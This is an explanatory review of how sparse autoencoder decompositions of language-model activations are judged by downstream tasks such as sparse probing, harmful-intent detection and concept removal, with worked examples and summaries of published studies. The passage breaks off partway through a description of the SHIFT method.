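# Judging decompositions of neural network activations by their performance on downstream tasks

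## Dictionaries of features and why researchers test them by use

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation, and later layers use these vectors to predict the next token. Any information the model has extracted from a passage, such as its language or subject, must be encoded in these activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, look for this information in the activations.

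Examining an activation one coordinate at a time reveals little about what it represents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a small language model in which one neuron (a single coordinate of an activation) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation, meaning that the network represents more features, or properties of its input, than it has coordinates by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. If only a few features are present on any one token, they can in principle be separated by finding a large dictionary of directions in which each activation is approximately the sum of a few entries.

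Researchers usually build these dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the large one. An SAE always produces some dictionary, and nobody has a list of the right directions to compare it with. So researchers now judge dictionaries by whether they can use them to detect a concept in text, delete it from the activations, change one fact without changing related ones, steer the model's output, or find something nobody had thought to label.

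### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE has two halves. In the basic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before introducing their suite of SAE tests, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $h$, and the decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

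ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ belongs to one latent, and a latent therefore has two aspects: an activation value $h_i$, which varies from token to token, and a decoder direction, the $i$-th column of $W_D$, which stays fixed once training ends. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' activation values, which pushes most of them to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ makes this penalty stronger. Other designs get sparsity differently. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK autoencoder, which drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

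Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $x = (3, 1)$, and a dictionary has four latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The encoder uses the same four directions, with biases of −0.2, −0.2, −3 and −0.2, and $b_D$ is zero. The encoder's sums are 2.8, 0.8, −0.4 and −3.2, so only the first two latents are active after ReLU. The reconstruction is $(2.8, 0.8)$, the squared error is 0.08, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.08 + 0.36 = 0.44. The number of active latents is two for this token, and the dictionary's L0 is the average of that count over many tokens.

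Researchers have mostly compared SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0. These are proxy measures, which need no task and no labels. Reconstruction may mean the squared error itself, or explained variance (one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the activations), or "loss recovered", which brings in the language model's own predictions:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

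Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's loss at predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when the whole activation is set to zero. If the three are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is 0.98, which looks close to perfect mostly because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

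### Why no answer key exists

A language model's training data contain the correct next token but not the features the model should form to predict it. Chanin (2026) writes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the "true features" are unknown, so nobody can directly measure how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned them. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that could serve as a test loss but found nothing satisfactory. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data together, but dictionaries with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than sparser ones. They instead inspected latents by hand, tracked how often each fired, checked reconstruction, and experimented on toy models whose features they had built in themselves.

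Good reconstruction at low L0 cannot fill the gap, as an extreme case shows. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1, an example that Gao and colleagues had also used. Such an SAE can have a separate latent for every activation. In the two-number example above, a single latent pointing along $(3, 1)$ rebuilds the activation exactly, with an activation value of 3.16. The error drops to zero, L0 from 2 to 1, and the loss from 0.44 to 0.32. Every proxy improves, but the latent shows only that the activation was $(3, 1)$.

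The same problem seems to occur in finite dictionaries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations, each made of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, with the dictionary size and target L0 set to the true values. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers expect in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all from among the most frequent features, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, had a close match for 3 of the 3,200. The artificial features were random directions firing independently, which nobody expects of a real network, so the percentages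 should not be assumed to hold there. But the experiment shows that an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score while finding almost none of the true features.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Variance is also an imperfect guide to what affects the model's behaviour. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that explained variance leaves out the effect of reconstruction errors on that behaviour, and according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a component with little variance can have a large effect when someone intervenes on it.

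### Splitting and absorption

Two patterns in trained SAEs make it even harder to say what the right dictionary would be. The first is feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same one-layer model and tracked the latents that fired on base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 512 latents, there was one for base64. With 4,096, there were three. One fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on base64 strings that encode readable ASCII text. With 16,384, there were many more.

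Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and with an uppercase "L". They remark that one latent or two may be more useful depending on the context. The split isn't obviously a mistake, but the dictionary's size determined which concepts got their own latent. Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations of features over latents for the individual features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents would cover them, with two active per object, but a larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active per object.

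Feature absorption is more troublesome, because the latent looks fine until someone checks where it fails to fire. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE in which latent 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a component along the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as that of 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off 1085 reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when the experimenters first removed the "starts with S" component from 1085.

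The training loss causes absorption. Every "short" starts with S, so an SAE that represented both features separately would fire two latents on it. Suppose the two features are perpendicular directions of length 1. Two latents at value 1 incur a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the activation just as exactly at a value of 1.41, provided that the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but when one fired only in the presence of another, the more general latent did not fire where the specific one was active. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, which look best on a plot of reconstruction against L0.

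### The common form of a downstream test

A downstream task is a job done with the dictionary and scored by its result. The jobs vary a good deal, but the tests share a basic structure. The sparse probing test in SAEBench is a simple example.

The experimenter starts with a dictionary that was trained without labels and stays fixed throughout the test. The task is a yes-or-no classification, such as deciding whether a biography belongs to a member of a given profession. SAEBench has 35 such tasks, each with 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. To choose latents, the experimenter averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text, compares the averages for positive and negative examples, and takes the one, two or five latents with the largest differences. The experimenter then trains a classifier on only those latents, measures its accuracy on the held-out texts, and compares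 the result with a baseline, which is another method given the same examples.

Without a limit on how many latents it can use, a classifier could use all of them. Because the latents together nearly rebuild the activation, it would then perform about as well as one trained on the activation itself. With a limit of one latent, the test measures whether a concept has its own latent. A dictionary that splits the concept between two latents therefore scores lower, even if each latent captures its half well.

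The selection rule matters too. It uses labels, so although the dictionary was trained without supervision, the test as a whole is supervised, and a poor rule can make a good dictionary look bad. Where the job is to change the model, the skeleton is the same but the chosen latents are altered and decoded. Experimenters often add the original reconstruction error back in, so that the model receives

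$$x' = x + W_D(h' - h)$$

where $h'$ is the altered vector of latents. That way only the intended edit reaches the later layers, and the SAE's inaccuracy does not get mixed up with it.

A weak baseline runs the same test on individual coordinates of the activation. Beating it shows only that the dictionary improves on neurons. A supervised baseline is more demanding because it uses the labelled examples and the whole activation, and it does not need the dictionary. Two supervised baselines recur throughout the literature.

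A logistic regression probe learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ and estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Training picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, where $y$ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The one-latent probe that Gao and colleagues ran on 61 classification tasks is essentially the same, except that it replaces the vector $x$ with the value of a single latent, chosen by trying every latent and keeping the best.

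Difference-in-means needs no training at all. One takes the average activation over examples with the concept and subtracts the average over examples without it:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

If the averages are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, then $v = (2, 0)$. We can classify a new activation by projecting it onto $v$ and comparing the result with a threshold. We can also intervene by adding $v$ to activations or removing their component along it. The logistic probe can classify better when the coordinates are correlated, since it can weight them jointly, whereas difference-in-means has very little to tune.

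Both baselines require someone to already have the concept in mind and labelled examples of it. An SAE can be trained once and then used to study concepts that come up later. This is the main reason that losing to a probe on a known concept does not by itself show that the SAE is useless. Probes are also used to evaluate SAEs. The absorption test in SAEBench has no independent ground truth for the "starts with S" direction, so it uses the logistic probe's direction and measures the SAE against it.

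### Two readings of a task score

Suppose one latent detects French text with 97% accuracy. This can be read as evidence that the network has a feature for French and that the dictionary has found it. Gao and colleagues present their probe test this way, as a check on whether an SAE recovers features that one expects to be there, and they concede that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Chanin also treats an SAE's quality as how closely its directions align with meaningful features, and requires a good metric to track the true answer where there is one, as in synthetic data.

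On the other reading, the 97% matters in itself, not as evidence of something else. Somebody wanted to detect French, and a dictionary that does this well is good to that extent. Karvonen and colleagues lean toward this reading when they argue for evaluating SAEs by the properties practitioners care about, though they describe some of their own tests, including sparse probing, as diagnostic.

A dictionary's task score can be treated as evidence that it found the model's features or as the standard itself, and these two readings lead to different conclusions when a dictionary scores well for the wrong reasons. If a dictionary whose decoder directions were drawn at random and never trained matches a trained SAE on some task, the result discredits the test as evidence about features. But if the score is the standard, the random dictionary is as good as the trained one for that task and takes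 less compute to make. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with frozen random directions to test the evidential reading in this way. A low score is also ambiguous, since the SAE may have missed a feature or the network may never have had one corresponding to the experimenter's label, but the SAE is equally poor in both cases for someone who only needs a French detector.

Task-relative adequacy makes the second reading precise. It requires a purpose, a score that measures how well the purpose is served, the minimum score the purpose requires, and the alternatives available to someone with the same data and budget. A decomposition is adequate for the purpose if it reaches the minimum and no alternative beats it by a margin that matters for that purpose. Calling a dictionary good is therefore incomplete without naming a purpose. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that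 fires on 95% of the words it should and misses an arbitrary 5%. That may be enough for collecting examples of such words. A latent with the same gaps would be a poor detector of deceptive behaviour, because the cases it misses could be the important ones.

Earlier work aimed for a single correct decomposition. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had no size limit. They stayed agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Leask and colleagues spell out this ideal as a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing left out) and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They doubt that SAEs find such a set, so they advise researchers either to look for one by other means or to try SAEs of several sizes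 and keep whichever suits the task.

Correctness in this sense depends only on the decomposition and the network, whereas adequacy also depends on the purpose and the available alternatives. A dictionary can therefore stop being adequate when someone invents a better probe, even though the dictionary itself hasn't changed. Neither property guarantees the other. A canonical set of features, if one exists, might be too fine-grained to be much use for a particular task, while a dictionary full of composites like "blue square" might do that task very well.

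## Detecting a known concept with a few latents

The simplest task for a dictionary is to detect an already labelled concept. The usual test is k-sparse probing, in which a classifier may use only $k$ latents. SAEBench's sparse probing test is a special case. It is hard for a dictionary to outperform the baseline on this task, since anyone with labelled texts can train an ordinary probe on the raw activations.

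### How k-sparse probing works

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to test whether a language model represents a concept with one neuron or many. They trained classifiers restricted to $k$ neurons and varied $k$. They covered more than 100 features, from the language of a document to the occupation of a named person, in seven open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to a concept such as Python code. In the early layers, many features appeared only as combinations of neurons that each also responded to unrelated things.

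The awkward step is choosing the $k$ units. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million possible pairs and roughly $10^{19}$ possible sets of five, so nobody tries them all. The common shortcut scores each latent separately by how far its mean activation differs between the two classes:

$$s_i = \left| \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_i^{(j)} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_i^{(j)} \right|$$

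Here $P$ is the set of positive training texts, $N$ is the set of negative ones, and $h_i^{(j)}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on text $j$. The classifier uses the $k$ latents with the largest scores. Gurnee and colleagues also tried an exact search, which is feasible only for small $k$, and a procedure that repeatedly retrains the probe and drops the neurons with the smallest weights. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues kept the difference in means because it had done about as well as the more elaborate methods.

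The meaning of a probe's score depends on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If every text in the dataset is a person's name, the probe can't distinguish a unit for politicians from a unit for political content in general. If the negatives are random tokens, it can't distinguish a unit for politicians from a unit for people. A high score shows that some unit separates these positives from these negatives, but the experimenter's name for the difference may be wrong.

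SAEBench takes its 35 tasks from five datasets: biographies sorted by profession, Amazon reviews sorted by product and sentiment, European Parliament proceedings sorted by language, GitHub files sorted by programming language, and news articles sorted by topic. Karvonen and colleagues cut each text to 128 tokens and skip the first 150 characters of each GitHub file, because many files open with a licence notice. All their SAEs clearly beat a probe on individual coordinates of the activation, which scored 0.65 at the layer they studied in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. But the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, so the test did little to distinguish them.

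### A worked example

Suppose the held-out set has 100 positive and 100 negative texts, and the top latent fires on 80 of the positives and 5 of the negatives. A classifier that predicts the concept is present whenever this latent fires gets 80 positives and 95 negatives right, so its accuracy is 175/200 = 0.875. A second latent fires on 15 of the 20 positives that the first one missed, and on nothing else. If the classifier predicts the concept is present when either latent fires, it gets 95 positives and 95 negatives right, and accuracy rises to 0.95.

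| | Accuracy | Precision (share of detections that are correct) | Recall (share of positives found) | F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the score at $k = 1$ suggests that the dictionary has a latent close to the concept. The latent's precision is higher than its recall, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that a unit may represent something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French text. Higher recall than precision suggests that the unit represents a broader concept or responds to several unrelated things. In an SAE, feature absorption could also explain the 20 missed texts, because a more specific latent may fire on them instead. Someone has to read the missed texts to find out why the latent missed them.

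The second latent alone is a poor detector, with an accuracy of 0.575. Adding it to the first raises accuracy by 7.5 points because it fires exactly where the first one fails, which suggests that the dictionary splits the concept across the two latents. SAEBench's absorption test uses a similar rule for words that begin with a given letter, counting an additional latent as part of a split feature if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. The rise here is 0.085. The split is a drawback for someone who wants one readable latent per concept, but it doesn't hurt a detector that uses both latents.

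The ranking rule can leave out the second latent. If every latent has a value of 1 when it fires, the first latent's score $s_i$ is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 and the second's is 0.15. A third latent that fires on 70 of the same 80 positives and the same 5 negatives would score 0.65 and take second place. Accuracy at $k = 2$ would then stay at 0.875, even though the dictionary contains a better pair. The rule also ranks some latents higher merely because their values are typically large. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes a new way to learn dictionaries, corrects for this by dividing each entry's activation by the entry's average value when active, and only then ranking the entries.

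Whether 0.95 is a good score depends on how well a logistic probe does on the whole activation. If the probe reaches 0.99, the dictionary has lost some of the information or spread it over more latents than the test allows. If the probe also reaches only 0.95, the remaining errors probably come from the labels or the language model.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on 113 yes-or-no datasets. These range from tasks that are easy for a language model, such as recognising the phrase "living room" in a sentence, to difficult ones, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 models, and took activations from the last token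 of each text at layer 20, where the baselines did best.

Their SAE probes were less sparse than SAEBench's. Accuracy improved with more latents and with a higher L0, so they mostly used $k = 16$ and $k = 128$ latents and picked the SAEs with the largest L0 at three widths. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all on raw activations. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

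An SAE probe could win on some datasets by luck, and a researcher who picked the winners after seeing the test results would get too rosy a picture. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method in advance. This person trains every available method, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. With $B$ for the set of baselines and $S$ for the SAE probes, the benefit of having SAEs is

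$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B \cup S\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B\big)$$

where "best" means best on validation data. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method an arrow. The difference can be negative. If an SAE probe scores 0.92 on validation against 0.91 for logistic regression, the practitioner switches to it. If the two then score 0.88 and 0.90 on the test data, having the SAE has cost 0.02.

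They didn't expect SAEs to help when data were plentiful, because an SAE's reconstruction loses information. They hoped SAEs would help in difficult conditions, where using only a few meaningful latents might keep a probe from fitting noise.

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC slightly lower with SAEs available |
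| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression better on average |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Logistic regression usually better |

Validation data is a poor guide to the test data in the last two conditions, so for those they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They repeated all the experiments except covariate shift on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage for SAEs.

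Kantamneni and colleagues admit that the selection procedure slightly disadvantages SAEs, because having several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will score well on validation data by chance. But SAEs also lost when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, so the procedure doesn't explain the result. In a post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels say they were at first excited by SAE wins on some very noisy datasets, but the wins disappeared once they had to choose the method by validation score.

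The covariate shift tests show one way an SAE probe can fail. Latent 122774 in one dictionary detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of at least 0.99. When the experimenters translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French, so it was mostly detecting the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

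They also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in performance on shifted data. One language model described the top eight latents for each of three tasks, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance so that the experimenters could drop the least relevant latents. This raised AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks but did not help on the third. Both gains were small compared with the loss caused by the shift. The ranking was also not always reliable. For "living room", the model ranked a latent described as laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences.

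### The effect of a stronger baseline

An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. That experiment took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried this pooling on 60 of their datasets with $k = 128$, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

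The baseline in that comparison still saw only the last token. The Anthropic experiment had pooled its baseline too, by taking the maximum of each coordinate of the activation, but single coordinates rarely mean much and this pooling worked badly. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one, which learns two vectors $q$ and $v$ and scores a text as

$$\sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

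where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $q$ determines which tokens count and $v$ determines what to look for in them. With this probe among the baselines, and both sides free to use either pooled or last-token methods, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that reads the whole text with one that doesn't.

The same study tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes on newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction at a given L0 improved over that period, while performance on this task improved little or not at all.

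### Faults in the datasets

A probe's weights are hard to interpret, while a latent often comes with a description and examples of the text it fires on. Kantamneni and colleagues used these to look for problems in their own data, and SAEs did better at this task. One dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76, but many of its apparent mistakes were sentences like "He will can go", which the dataset labels grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority verdict of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. On those sentences, the latent did considerably better than logistic regression. Over the whole test set, the two were about equally accurate when judged by the models' verdicts, so the latent must have done somewhat worse where the verdict and label matched.

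Another task is to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. The best latent, with an AUC of 0.82, fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In three news-topic tasks, a single latent scored about 0.99. The researchers attribute this to the length of the texts, since the same latent scored 1.0 at identifying short texts. Without that comparison, a score of 0.99 for "sports news" would look like proof that the dictionary has a latent for sports news.

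They later got similar findings from logistic regression. Among the sentences labelled grammatical, those that an ordinary probe most confidently called ungrammatical were mostly ungrammatical. When they ran the human-or-ChatGPT probe over about 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. So neither discovery required an SAE. Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs considerably easier to use, because the public site Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents. They also doubt that their baseline would detect a spurious feature that was only the second or third most important, since a probe gives a single direction that mixes all the features together. SAEs may plausibly be faster and better at finding secondary faults, but the study didn't measure either.

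### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more in-depth test of one concept, whether a user's request has harmful intent. They chose it because people care about the answer and because they thought SAE probes might outperform ordinary ones. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including ones that reflect coincidental patterns in the training set. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should detect the concept itself and keep working when the prompts change.

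For training they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection of prompts for testing model safety, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The unfamiliar test set came from other sources and included harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. They added jailbreaks, text meant to get round a model's refusals, to some harmful prompts, which still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous by adding an instruction, such as one to count the words in the text. Training used four jailbreaks and two innocuous instructions. The unfamiliar set used two other jailbreaks and two other instructions, which asked the model to repeat the text in capitals or to list synonyms. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

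A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes using five or more latents closed most of the gap with the linear probe on familiar data, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training set and generalise to similar prompts. These probes did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, although the team had predicted the opposite.

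The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents. Compared with a probe on the original activations, these probes scored less than 0.003 lower on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the retrained ones. The part of the activation that the SAEs failed to reconstruct apparently contained information that was useful mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

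An SAE helped to clean the linear probe's training data, which complicates the comparison. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues found that one that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training sources, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests. Without the SAE's help, the probe might have generalised less well, although they think they could probably have found the problems another way, given more time.

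### What the harmful-intent result tests

The team gives several possible explanations for its result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not capture it in a few latents. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Or it may have represented accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, so that a sparse probe was no more likely to use the real ones.

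Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a more general objection in an exchange on X, which he copied into the post's comments. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes on those latents might generalise no better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tests the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and he thought the arguments for that claim had been fairly weak from the start. He was glad to have the negative result but thought it was a mistake to present it as a limitation of SAEs.

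Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that the team's lower opinion of SAEs came from several failed applications and known defects such as absorption, and that this experiment was only one factor. He defended the test by arguing that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with an SAE probe that performed nearly as well as the linear probe. He argued that a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAE was bad.

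Marks accepts that known defects count against SAEs specifically. But he regards a linear probe used only as a classifier as outside interpretability, since nobody examines the direction it finds. When such a probe performs better, he thinks this shows that the task needed interpretability less than people supposed. He thinks it would be fairer to let a person use the descriptions of latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. DeepMind selected the latents for its probes by statistics alone.

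Marks seems right that the sparse probes' failure doesn't show that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing, and they suggest trying the comparison on models trained on board games, where researchers know what the features should be. But Marks's objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions. Those could use everything in the SAE's output, and they would have matched the probe on the original activations if nothing were missing. Their worse performance is evidence that these particular SAEs lose useful information. Nanda's practical argument also holds. Whatever the explanation, the SAEs were inadequate for this job by the standard of task-relative adequacy, because the linear probe performed better and took little compute.

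Another reader under the post asked whether the test was about the model's concept of harmful intent or the datasets'. The model might have a concept that almost matches the datasets' definition. An SAE that had found the model's concept would then do worse than a probe trained on the datasets' labels. The reader suggested using the latents to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse. This would better test whether the latents match the model's own concepts, though a company that wants to catch harmful requests by its own definition would still want the probe.

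### Later results

SAEBench has since added a test called sae-probes, based on the 113 datasets. Chanin found it the most reliable of the SAEBench scores he audited. He reports that a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents reaches an accuracy of 0.763 on sae-probes with one latent and 0.800 with five. On the original SAEBench datasets, the same SAE scores 0.722 and 0.852. Using five latents instead of one therefore raises accuracy by 13 points on the original datasets but by less than 4 on sae-probes, so conclusions about how finely a dictionary splits its concepts depend heavily on which concepts the experimenter chose.

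Researchers now use sae-probes mainly to compare one dictionary with another. *Beyond SAEs*, for example, compares its dictionaries with six SAE designs. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces another design and finds that its best version for this test has 320 latents active at once, well above the 20 to 200 that researchers usually aim for. This fits Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that a higher L0 makes for better probes. With 40 active latents and a dictionary of about 32,000, the existing Matryoshka SAE matched the new design at one layer and beat it at another. Such comparisons can show that dictionaries are improving, but a raw-activation baseline is needed to tell whether they have caught up with ordinary probes.

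*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) includes that baseline in tests on eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, and the SAE never beats it. The paper also tries a method that finds the active entries for each activation by repeated optimisation, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in a single pass. This method beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 1.2 percentage points on average. It beat the raw-activation probe on six, with a mean accuracy of 92.38% against the probe's 92.21%. The paper carries a corrigendum, and a lead of 0.17 points would be small in any case. But the comparison with the SAE suggests that a better way of computing the sparse code can recover some of the accuracy that SAE probes lose.

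A few studies report that SAE probes outperform baselines. Gallifant and colleagues found this in 2025 on safety-related datasets, using all the latents, pooling over tokens, and reducing each latent to on or off, but their baseline used only the last token. The on-or-off step made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it in their own pooled setup. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the positive and negative findings need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in how they select latents, combine tokens, train classifiers and build baselines. It cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since Kantamneni and colleagues also tested pooled probes.

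Most of this evidence comes from Gemma 2 models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses the newer Gemma 3-4B and compares a trained SAE with a dictionary that needs no training, built from the signs of the activation's individual coordinates. The untrained dictionary came close to the SAE on four datasets. For professions in biographies it kept at least 99.6% of the SAE's accuracy at every $k$, and for a set of encyclopedia topics the two tied at $k = 20$. The SAE's advantage was confined to small $k$ on two of the datasets. It was largest for identifying languages, where two latents were enough for a score of 0.999 or better. Karvonen and colleagues had found single coordinates far behind SAEs in Gemma-2-2B, so the choice of model or the use of signs may matter a great deal. On these datasets, training a dictionary helped mostly when the classifier used only one or two entries, and for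 many of the concepts it hardly helped at all.

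## Removing a concept by switching latents off

Removing a concept with a dictionary is harder than detecting it, because many latents may carry the same concept. If twenty latents respond to gender, one of them may be enough to sort biographies by gender, but switching that one off leaves the other nineteen on. Experimenters set the chosen latents to zero, then check whether the concept is gone and whether everything else is intact.

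### SHIFT

When two properties always coincide in the training data, a classifier meant to detect one can learn the other instead. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for repairing such a classifier, called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). They used professional biographies from the same dataset as SAEBench's profession tasks. In their training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

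The classifier was a linear probe on activations from Pythia-70M, averaged over the tokens of each biography. On the balanced set, it gave the right profession 61.9% of the time. If we read "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to predict gender.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs at several points in every layer of the model and estimated how much each latent mattered to the classifier. With $m$ for the classifier's loss on a text $x$, the effect of zeroing latent $i$ is

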